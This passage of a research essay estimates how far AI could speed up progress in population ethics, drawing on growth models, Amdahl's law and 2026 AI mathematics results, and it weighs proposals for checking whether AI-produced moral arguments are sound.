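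Cotton-Barratt also discusses the Pareto distribution, an alternative that needs no maximum. On this model the chance that the problem is still unsolved falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in labour. A number called the shape parameter sets that factor. If it is 0.05, a thousandfold increase in labour has a 29 per cent chance of success; if it is 0.1, the chance is 50 per cent; if it is 1, success is practically certain. Cotton-Barratt sees no obvious way to work out the shape parameter from first principles, and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. Such a sample would leave out the problems they failed to solve, which is the kind of bias that worried Bergal.

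Both models assume that the problem can be solved. A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long to expect to practise a Harry Potter spell before it works, and he agreed that the formula gives only the chance of success if success is possible. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people could ever determine α should therefore halve the 30 per cent chance of success to 15 per cent. If the thousandfold increase then failed, she should lower her estimate of the chance that α can be determined to about 41 per cent.

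Past failure may also be weaker evidence of difficulty than the formula assumes. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models someone who has to come up with approaches to a problem and decide how much effort to give each one. When an attempt fails, she can't tell whether the problem is hard or the approach was bad. If population ethicists have spent their 10,000 person-years on bad approaches, a good one might need much less labour than that, and the formula should allow for this possibility.

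People may already have succeeded without knowing it. Cotton-Barratt rules out thresholds below the labour already spent only if people would have recognised a success. On a realist view, the correct value of α may already be in print. On an anti-realist view, someone may already hold a position that would survive further reflection. In either case, the remaining work would be to recognise it.

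## How much AI could speed up moral reasoning

At their present numbers, human specialists would need about 65,000 years to increase the total labour spent on population ethics a thousandfold. AI systems could supply that much labour far sooner, but how soon that produced answers would depend on the kind of labour.

### Copies, speed and quality

A company can get more thinking from AI by running more copies of a system, making each copy think faster, or building a system that thinks better.

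More copies of an AI, like more people, can do more work per year, but they don't shorten the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Faster copies get through that chain sooner. Better thinking reduces the amount of work needed. A system that immediately sees that an approach is hopeless saves the work others would have put into it, and may remove some steps from the chain.

| Change | Labour needed | Serial thinking time, at human speed | Calendar time |
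|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | Same | Same | Shorter, but never shorter than the chain |
| Faster copies | Same | Same | Shorter, except for fixed-time steps |
| Better thinking | Less | Less, if it avoids wrong turns | Shorter, because there is less to do |

In the example of a 1,000-person-year job with a 30-year chain of steps that must be done in order, a thousand AI copies working at human speed would still need 30 years. Ten copies working a hundred times as fast would supply the same amount of labour per year but finish in about one year. If better thinking halved both the total labour and the length of the chain, the thousand copies would need 15 years and the ten faster copies about six months.

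Quality may matter most. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, although people differ only modestly in brain size and years of education.

### A century of progress in a decade

In the same paper, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They use "technological progress" broadly enough to include population ethics in their list of the last century's achievements.

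Developers use about 4.5 times as much computation each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms make that computation about three times as productive. Together these increase effective training computation more than tenfold a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think cuts the computation needed to run a model of a given ability to about a tenth. The hardware available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so companies could run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. That is growth of 2,400 per cent a year, about 600 times the growth rate for human researchers, whose number rises by about 4 per cent a year.

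MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to eventually contribute as much to research as all human researchers do, and they ask what would happen over the next ten years. In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and other improvements have slowed, so AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. After a decade, it would still be about ten million times as large.

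To convert effort into progress they use a formula from growth economics:

rate of progress = constant × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4),

where S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so a hundred times as many of them make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent on A is negative because people find the easy ideas first. When A doubles, the same number of researchers make progress at about a fifth of the earlier rate. For progress to go ten times as fast, S has to jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. Over ten years that is roughly a 600-fold increase. The conservative scenario supplies ten million, and on this formula it yields more than 300 years of progress in ten. Even after a generous allowance for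 experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is far more growth than they need.

This derivation is hard to apply to ethics. Its exponents describe productivity in the whole economy, and nobody has a comparable measure for moral philosophy. The conclusion is also about average progress across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the world could get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and similar fields even if medicine did not advance. By the same reasoning, it could get that progress without any advance in ethics.

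A century's progress in ethics may also be small. Even at the pace suggested by Chalmers's optimistic reading of the record, it would add only 5 to 10 percentage points to the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions.

Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty needs only an amount of labour, so the growth figures can be applied to it without the formula. If AI labour on population ethics starts at 154 person-years a year, roughly what human specialists supply now, and grows fivefold a year, it adds up to about 900 million person-years within a decade. If 10,000 person-years have already been spent and the problem could need at most 10^14, the chance of solving it in that decade is about 50 per cent. If it could need up to 10^24, the chance is about 25 per cent. Both figures assume that the problem is soluble, that AI labour is as good as human labour,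 and that the work doesn't require long chains of dependent steps.

### Philosophy without laboratories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most where people can make progress by simulation or by a priori reasoning, which does not depend on observation. This gives ethics a clear advantage over most subjects. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that once there are enormous numbers of capable AIs, delays will mostly come from dealings with the physical world, such as experiments, and philosophers have few of those. They can look for a counterexample to a critical-level view, for example, without a laboratory. The blogger adds that this is a reason to expect any progress to be quick, but does not prove that AIs will be good at philosophy.

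AI systems might also be able to think in ways that people can't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AIs that concentrate on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that progress on the "eternal problems" has been slow because the human brain is poorly suited to philosophy. If Bostrom is right, people's past progress is a bad guide to what better minds could do, and making AIs better at philosophy might help more than running any number of extra copies.

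Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, defend a more modest claim. They consider tools for human philosophers rather than artificial philosophers, and think these tools could matter as much to the field as writing did. Some would find or summarise literature, or answer questions as a follower of some position might. The most interesting one would keep track of how thousands of philosophical claims support or undermine each other. A philosopher who adopted a threshold of 4 could then quickly find out whether it clashed with her views on well-being or personal identity. At present she may not learn this until a hostile referee points it out. Clay and Ontiveros don't say how many times faster the work would go, but there must be a limit to the speedup, since their philosophers still read the results and make up their own minds.

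### Research that has to happen in order

People who lead research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, sometimes complain that researchers in their field do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. They say that each newcomer with enough vision to lead sets off in a new direction, guided by intuitions that the existing leaders don't share. Assistants might double a leader's speed, but other leaders add almost nothing to it. If every leader's approach would take thirty years to work, hiring more leaders would not shorten the wait.

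Moral philosophy looks at least as hard to speed up by adding people. Philosophers mostly write alone, and twenty more of them probably would not have helped Parfit finish *Reasons and Persons* much earlier.

The thirty-year example is too pessimistic in one way, because some approaches take less time than others. Suppose each approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length in that range equally likely. One researcher would take 30 years on average. With nine researchers on separate approaches, the first success comes after 14 years on average, and with ninety-nine it comes after 10.4. Adding more researchers brings the average closer to 10 years but can't bring it below that, because no approach takes less than 10 years.

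Adding AI copies might speed up moral reasoning more than adding people would. The copies could all share the intuitions that guided the first one, so they would have no trouble working on the same approach. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite evidence that about half of the apparent waste from adding researchers arises because later recruits are less able, whereas copies would be equally able. But copies of one system may all miss the same objection.

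How much any of this helps depends on how much of the work resists being sped up. Computer scientists have a simple rule for this, Amdahl's law, which they use to predict how much faster a program will run on more processors:

total time = fixed part + remainder / speed-up.

Suppose ethics needs 1,000 more years of work at the present pace, and AI makes all of that work a thousand times as fast except for a part it can't speed up. If that part is 1 per cent of the work, the total is 10 + 990/1,000, or about 11 years. If it is 10 per cent, the total is 100 + 900/1,000, or about 101 years.

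| Fixed share of 1,000 years | Thousandfold speed-up | Millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 0.1% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 11 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 101 years | 100 years |

If 1 per cent of a 1,000-year job cannot be sped up, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold speed-up on the rest saves only about a year. Anyone who expects the whole job to take four weeks must believe that the part that cannot be sped up takes at most four weeks, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the 1,000 years.

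How much of the work is fixed depends on whether AI thinks faster than people. Suppose the 1,000 years consist of 10 years of steps that take a fixed time, 90 years of thinking that must be done in sequence, and 900 years of work that people could divide freely. If AI provides a thousand times the present workforce at human speed, the sequential thinking still takes 90 years and the whole job takes about 101. If each copy also thinks a hundred times as fast, the sequential thinking takes less than a year and the whole job about 11. The rows for 1 and 10 per cent can therefore describe the same work, done by faster AI in the first case and by human-speed AI in the second.

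The same law limits the tools that Clay and Ontiveros have in mind. If a philosopher spends a tenth of her time weighing arguments for herself, and the tools do everything else instantly, she can work at most ten times as fast as before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of this problem in a footnote. They suppose that a growing AI workforce would do the tasks that are easiest to divide first, so additional researchers would have less and less to do. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never got harder to find. Although they concede that their case "no longer seems clear" on this model, they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because some fields involve so little waiting. But a long chain of objections and replies can slow even a field that needs no equipment.

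### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians, like moral philosophers, work mostly by reasoning rather than experiment, and since 2026 there has been some direct evidence of what AI can do for them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that the research institute published on 1 September. The test has 68 conjectures from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most significant and difficult. Each AI model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and a limit of 72 hours. To succeed, it had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

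A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, in 15 and 16 hours, and four other models solved none. The test is harder than ordinary mathematics because translating a proof into Lean can be an enormous project. An earlier OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find a good argument and still run out of money before finishing the translation.

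Five weeks later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, roughly eleven for each family of results, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results.

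The proofs themselves are better than that, though their quality varies. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Even a Lean check doesn't settle everything. On 8 September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two.

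In late October, OpenAI announced two more results. One is a proof about the behaviour of waves that also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The other disproves a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI dates the Lean version of each proof to the day after the proof itself, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). Outside experts still have to assess both. OpenAI has withheld a third proof, which is 1,147 pages long and about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists checks whether it is correct.

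By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, many of them through the October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). As a rough comparison, Bergal's half-life of 117 years for mathematical conjectures implies that resolving a quarter of any set of open conjectures would take about 49 years. Here it took three months at most, a speed-up of about 200 times, which happens to be the factor that *For A Deep Reflection* requires. Projecting this speed-up forward would be rash, because Bergal's conjectures were a different sample and the remaining 51 problems are probably harder than the 17 already solved.

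Some of the gain may also come from a limited stock of human ideas. Experts consulted by Scientific American about an earlier set of results by Astra found that two of the most exciting ones built on ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. If much of the current burst of progress comes from combining published ideas, it could slow down once the models have worked through the literature.

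### Whether longer thinking keeps helping

Giving an AI system more computation for each question, usually called test-time scaling, can improve its answers without retraining. Before 2026, a member of the OpenAI team that prepared a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that increasing thinking time from minutes to hours had brought "surprising gains".

The 2026 evidence is more mixed. After the official test, Epoch AI gave Astra more attempts at the Erdős problems, with larger budgets, and spent over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the test. Astra solved three more problems for $363 to $1,384 each, all above the original limit. It solved none of the other 63, most of which got two to five attempts each, 172 in total.

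Spending about eleven times as much money produced two and a half times as many solutions. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from longer thinking, because Epoch changed the budgets, the set-up and the number of attempts together. Some of it was luck, since Astra solved one problem in two of four attempts and two others in one of three attempts each, so a single attempt would often have missed them. Epoch leaves proper measurement of the effect to future work.

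The pattern at least fits Cotton-Barratt's assumption that difficulty is spread over many factors of ten, so that each tenfold increase in effort solves a few more problems but leaves most unsolved. Within weeks, a different model, an unreleased OpenAI system, solved many of the same problems, apparently with a few hours of computing for a typical result. The comparison is loose, since that system did not have to write its proofs in Lean as it went, but it suggests that for hard problems the quality of the model matters more than extra computing time.

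Ethics has no scores of this kind, and longer thinking might have a different effect there. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that reasoning mainly makes a thinker's views more coherent, in which case someone who starts with the wrong views will keep them. A model that begins as a totalist could spend a thousand hours on the repugnant conclusion and end up with a better defence of totalism. Whether that is progress depends partly on how to check moral answers.

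### From mathematics to ethics

The mathematical results show that a question can resist experts for decades without needing decades of sequential thinking, which undermines one argument for expecting ethics to be slow. Several of the conjectures had been open for decades, but the successful attempts took hours. Much of the delay must have come from how few people were working on them and how slowly people work, or from nobody having had the right idea. The same could be true of the forty years since Parfit's argument for the repugnant conclusion.

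It is also reasonable to expect AI to speed up the parts of ethics that resemble mathematics. Population ethicists already prove impossibility theorems, and a system that can settle a conjecture overnight could presumably prove many more, or work out what every threshold from 0 to 10 implies in every case anyone has thought of. These would be negative and conditional results, the kind on which philosophers already agree, and they would narrow the choice of α but not settle it. If such work is half of what remains, and AI does it a thousand times as fast while the rest goes on at human speed, work that would have taken 1,000 years would take about 500.

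Mathematics is a weaker guide to the other half. The Erdős problems were already stated exactly, whereas in philosophy, finding the right way to state a problem can take most of the effort. Developers also train models by rewarding good answers, which is much easier when a computer can check whether an answer is correct. The OpenAI researchers who spoke to Scientific American expected harder tasks to be more loosely specified and difficult to judge, and α is an extreme case of this.

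Mathematicians are also finding that they can't read as fast as the model writes. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, but when Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, hardly anyone understood it or any of the other proofs. A certificate lets mathematicians use a result before they understand it. Nobody can issue one for a value of α, so people who wanted to judge the argument for that value themselves would have to read it. If the argument were as long as the proof that the five physicists are checking, reading it at twenty pages a day would take eight weeks, about as long as the shortest estimates allow for the whole of ethics.

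## Checking whether an answer to a moral question is right

Reading an argument only helps someone who can tell whether it is sound. Suppose AI systems produce a million arguments about the right value of α, of which 100 are sound, and a panel of philosophers accepts 95 per cent of the sound arguments and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. The panel would approve 95 sound arguments and about 50,000 unsound ones, so an approved argument would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of being sound. Faster AI would produce the arguments sooner without improving those odds. For an approved argument to be more likely sound than not, the panel would have to accept less than 0.01 per cent of the unsound arguments. The proof checker Lean comes close to that standard in mathematics, provided the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, but no comparable check exists for arguments about α.

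The panel would also need a lot of time. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a short criticism of a short philosophical text. At ten minutes each, a million criticisms would take 83 person-years. The 1,540 or so specialists in normative ethics could rate them in about three weeks if they did nothing else, but a billion criticisms would take them 54 years. With enough criticisms, people would have to let AI do the rating as well, and they would need a reason to trust it.

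### Philosophy that people cannot check

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He originally saw three ways to do this with advanced AI. People could answer the questions beforehand and program the answers into the AI. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, which he calls solving metaphilosophy, and program that understanding into the AI. Or an AI could learn to reason philosophically from people or simulations of them. Others later suggested the long reflection, and AI systems that stay under their users' control and protect the users who care about philosophy until those users have worked out the answers. Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on each route, because of competition, coordination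 failures and how easily people's values can be corrupted.

One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had not claimed the list was complete, but that if people search for some time and find only difficult approaches, that is evidence the problem is hard. Another commenter suggested that a cooperative AI could help solve metaphilosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so AI probably won't help much unless people have already made progress on it. This commenter thought AI might have more room to improve at philosophy than at technology, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, but called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Dai expected the opposite, because the market pays more for technical ability.

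Dai wants metaphilosophy to lead to an AI that can distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. In the 2024 exchange with Aldred, RobertM describes a version of the worry in which developers have already built AI that does what they intend. They would like to hand philosophy over to it, but can't because they can't check its work very well. They are left with their existing abilities, while someone else may do something foolish with a different AI.

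This is a strong objection to handing over philosophy on trust, but "very well" is a matter of degree. Patients rely on surgeons whose reasoning they cannot check, because surgeons have track records. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman said that even if AI systems can make great advances, society may still need to do a lot of work to be able to trust, verify and test their advice. Several proposals try to provide something like a track record for moral philosophy.

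| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating ladder | Philosophers' grades for AI reasoning | A series of AIs, each of which grades the next | Graders may reward skill that doesn't lead to the truth |
| Shulman's plan | AIs with different rules of reasoning, and tests with known answers | Moral answers from the AIs that do best | Rules that pass the tests may not work in ethics |
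| Agreement | Answers from separately built AIs | The answers they have in common | All the AIs may make the same mistake |
| Formal proof | Exactly stated premises | What follows from them | The premises may be false |

### The escalating ladder

The ladder proposed by Bentham's Bulldog relies on the fact that people usually recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. Many readers can see that Parfit's work is excellent without being able to match it. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on their reasoning, and developers would modify the systems to improve their grades. If the philosophers can judge work slightly above their own level, this should produce AIs slightly better than most philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. Graders would mark skill and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion, so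 a totalist should give a high mark to a good defence of a threshold of 4.

Cooper and colleagues give some grounds for thinking the first rung would hold. They argue that arguments are easier to assess than conclusions, especially in context. Someone who can't say whether utilitarianism is true can still see that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is nearly irrelevant to a utilitarian who has restricted her theory to finite cases. Their dataset contains 951 criticisms of 442 positions, about half of them written by AI. Raters scored, among other things, how central the attacked issue was, how successful the attack was and whether its claims were correct, then gave each criticism an overall score from 0 to 1.

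One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this criticism 0, 0 and 0.05, since a report of somebody's belief is a factual claim whatever the belief is about. Claude Opus 4, an AI model, gave it 0.9. Another criticism is that the second premise is the moral one, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1. They agreed closely about which criticism worked, as the ladder requires.

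That was one of its largest mistakes. To compare models overall, Cooper and colleagues asked them to rank criticisms of the same position, and penalised each wrong ordering by the difference between the human marks. Random ordering scored 0.173 and GPT-5, the best of the mid-2025 models, scored 0.080, a little under half the error of guessing. The comparison uses only the marks of Cooper, who rated nearly all the criticisms. Models may also have relied partly on style, because the long criticisms written by the research team were almost always strong and the AI-written ones were more often weak. But the team included some criticisms because the best AI judges disagreed about them, which made the task harder. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so current models may well be better judges than GPT-5 was.

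Grading errors matter more when each generation learns from the previous one's marks than they do in a single test. Suppose each generation has a 5 per cent chance of teaching the next a persuasive bad habit that no later grader can detect. The chance of avoiding all such habits is then 60 per cent over ten generations and 36 per cent over twenty.

Even perfect grading of skill might not lead to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian are equally good philosophers. A test of *MoReBench* (2025), a set of moral dilemmas with marking criteria written by experts, had a similar result. One group of experts wrote high-quality essays of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas, and a second group wrote high-quality essays arguing for the opposite conclusions. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.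 This pleased the designers, who wanted criteria that did not favour one line of reasoning. But training an AI to score well on such criteria would not steer it towards the true conclusion.

The blogger replies that anyone who is competent enough in biology can see that evolution happened, and that enough competence in philosophy may reveal the right moral theory in the same way. People also know some things that formal skill alone can't establish, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age, although that hypothesis is logically consistent. These comparisons show that people can know things they can't directly verify. They are less helpful for α, because biologists had fossils to go on, and almost everyone rejects the five-minute universe before studying any philosophy.

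### Selecting the best reasoners on questions with answers

Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, uses questions with verifiable answers instead of human graders. Developers train many superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning. The rules might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, simplicity or fitting the data, and in whether they trust judgements about particular cases or general principles. The developers then test all the AIs on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where the answers can be checked. Finally, they put moral questions to the AIs that did best, and trust the answers.

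The plan depends on good reasoning being the same in both kinds of subject. Suppose two AIs score equally well on the tests. One trusts judgements about cases, recoils from population C and concludes that α is above 1. The other looks for the simplest principle and sets α at zero. The test results give no reason to prefer either answer. A clear win for the second AI wouldn't settle the matter either, since it might only show that simple theories work well in physics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with, which an AI that forecasts well might still lack.

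A partial reply is that people often misjudge large numbers because they can't picture them, and a superintelligence would presumably not have this bias. Researchers could test an AI for it, because an AI that treats a million deaths much like a thousand will make bad forecasts. If the AIs that handled large numbers best also lost the urge to recoil from C, that would support the totalist's claim that the urge comes from a failure of imagination. The blogger also suggests combining the answers of several top-scoring AIs, and says it is hard to see what could assure people of an AI's moral answers if this plan can't. That is a good reason to try the plan, but people may have to do without such assurance.

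Cooper and colleagues have some indirect evidence on whether ability carries over from verifiable questions to philosophical ones. They compared how well models ranked criticisms with and without "thinking", extra reasoning that developers train mainly on mathematics and programming. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The researchers' best guess is that training on questions with checkable answers doesn't generalise to philosophical ones. Yet models that were better in general were also better judges. GPT-5's error was 0.080, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4.1, so some general ability seems to help with philosophy. Nobody has tried the plan itself, and this study measured how well models judge arguments, which may differ from how well they choose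 conclusions.

The plan may be easier to carry out for some anti-realists. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral facts are facts about what people would value under certain conditions, an AI's answers are predictions that people can verify. Researchers could ask each AI to predict what a thousand volunteers would think about C after a month of study, run the study, and select the AI whose prediction was closest. But predictions about idealised reflection would be much harder to check, because it might last much longer than a month and its outcome might depend on the order in which people met the arguments.

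### Agreement between independent systems

Another suggestion is to trust answers that different AIs agree on. Suppose five AIs independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right. All five will be right about 17 per cent of the time and all five wrong about 0.2 per cent of the time. So if all five agree, there is an almost 99 per cent chance that they are right.

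But if they all learned the answer from the same books, they always agree, and the chance that they are right is still 70 per cent. If there is an even chance that they share a source in this way, a unanimous answer has only a 74 per cent chance of being right, so even a moderate suspicion of a common source removes most of the value of agreement.

Language models do have largely the same sources, and they can reproduce a profession's opinions closely. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) had a language model play the parts of many physicists and philosophers of science, and compared its answers to 30 philosophical statements with those of real ones. The average gap was 8.4 per cent for the physicists and 8.9 per cent for the philosophers, although the prompts gave little more than each person's field and career stage. This shows that a model could match expert opinion without having any independent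 evidence for it, though not that the model's own answers merely copy the experts', since it was imitating them on request. If five models all favoured objective-list theories of well-being, for example, they might only be repeating the 53 per cent of philosophers who accept them.

Bentham's Bulldog sees some advantage in this inheritance, since AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, for example that pointless agony is bad. Developers could make the systems more independent by removing all population ethics from one system's training data, then see what it concludes about α. Agreement between that system and the others would be better evidence, though all of them would still have learned from people who share many moral intuitions. An anti-realist who thinks that what is right depends on human attitudes would say that an AI should learn from people. But even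 on that view, five systems that learned the same attitudes from the same texts provide little more evidence than one.

The blogger recommends using several methods and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the ladder's first graders, the builders of Shulman's AIs and the training data all reflect the same academic culture. Disagreement is easier to interpret, at least for a realist, because if two systems give different values for α, at least one is wrong.

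### Proofs in ethics

A proof can make it almost certain that a conclusion follows from its premises, which is a narrower question than whether the conclusion is right. Parfit's argument for the repugnant conclusion is easy to set out formally. It has one premise for each of its two steps, and a third which says that if X is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is better than Z. A computer could check that the conclusion follows, and a totalist and a critical-level theorist would both accept the result but still disagree about the first premise.

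Some powerful proofs don't help determine the threshold α. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. This theorem concerns a fixed set of people, so N is fixed and N × (Q − α) equals N × Q minus a constant. The options therefore rank in the same order whatever the value of α.

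Proofs can still give someone a reason to change her beliefs. If a philosopher is 90 per cent confident in each of Parfit's three premises, there is at most a 30 per cent chance that at least one of them is false, so she should be at least 70 per cent confident in the conclusion. If she is only 10 per cent confident in the conclusion, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 90 per cent, or 30 per cent each if she spreads them evenly. She can't consistently be 90 per cent confident in each premise and 10 per cent confident in the conclusion, so she has to decide which to change.

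AI already seems to help with this kind of work. According to Wiblin, MacAskill says ChatGPT Pro gave him an enormous boost in formal philosophy by letting him formalise parts of a theory that were beyond his mathematical training. But this is one philosopher's experience, and it concerns the part of ethics that is easiest to check. Even there, someone without the training to write the mathematics may also need help to check it.

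### How good AI philosophy is now

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, reports that experts could tell GPT-3's imitations of the philosopher Daniel Dennett from his own writing better than chance, but less reliably than expected.

Later systems did much better. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) describes a blind test that researchers repeated every year from 2023 to 2025. Philosophers rated anonymous answers to philosophical questions, some from an AI and some from other human experts. By 2025 the AI scored 4.6 for clarity, against 3.9 for the humans, and it also did better on depth and originality. Over the same period the philosophers became more critical of the idea that AI could really think. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Dillion and colleagues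 in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

High ratings show that experts like the answers. But Dai worries that raters can't always tell good arguments from persuasive ones, in which case a system could get high ratings for arguments that are persuasive but not good. Bentham's Bulldog, who is more optimistic than Dai, still ranks current models below philosophy PhD students and above most undergraduates. This ranking is only an impression, but it may reflect the difference between writing one good answer and having a good idea that survives months of criticism.

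MoReBench tries to be more objective by breaking good moral reasoning into separate criteria. For each dilemma, experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria, such as whether a response identifies the people affected, and an AI judge decides which ones the response meets. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar argue that this underrates them, because an answer to a dilemma doesn't have to mention every relevant consideration. They had the models write the criteria, as the experts had done.

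On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models' lists covered between 84 and 89 per cent of the experts' lists. In a comparison of eleven models on 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts, the models listed 5,748 items that the experts missed, and the experts listed 2,542 that the models missed. Nearly two-thirds of the models' surplus, however, was in a category that Zhu and Lazar call practical wisdom or framing. This includes advice such as presenting both sides fairly, and they concede that some philosophers would not count such items as moral considerations. The two sides were about equal on consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 items found only by models and 917 found only by experts.

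Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the experts' 11,450 criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After they had these rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. But GPT-5.4 decided which criteria to change and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, so AI models were correcting the standard by which people judge AI models. This is already a small version of the ladder, and it has the same problem. If the two models favour criteria that models meet easily, the scores will rise even though the reasoning is no better. The new criteria also separate good models from bad ones less well. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 per cent, less than three points behind the best.

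Zhu and Lazar point out that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether 60 per cent on this benchmark is better or worse than human performance. The experts' essays used to test *MoReBench* offer a rough comparison. Even the high-quality essays averaged only 53 to 55 per cent, less than any of the 13 models scored on the original criteria, so a score of 70 per cent is clearly not a sign of incompetence. This doesn't show that the models reason better than the experts, because the essays were short and covered only 30 dilemmas, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

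In other experiments, models' judgements were easily swayed. Shaw and colleagues, cited by Zhu and Lazar, shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent by adding irrelevant emotional details, even in cases with little ambiguity. Cheung and colleagues found that models have stronger versions of some human biases in moral decisions. A model can therefore identify nearly all the relevant considerations and still give an unreliable verdict. This matters for α, because philosophers have known most of the considerations for decades and mainly disagree about how to weigh them.

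### A 60 per cent guess, and whether people would listen

Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of "maybe 60%" that AI systems able to answer the main moral questions correctly are possible in principle. This is the blogger's personal judgement, not based on data, and it comes with no date. Cotton-Barratt's model gave rapidly growing AI labour about a 50 per cent chance of settling population ethics within a decade if the problem can be solved. If there is a 60 per cent chance that it can be, the overall chance falls to about 30 per cent. The blogger is more confident of a weaker claim, that AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than humans even if they don't reach them.

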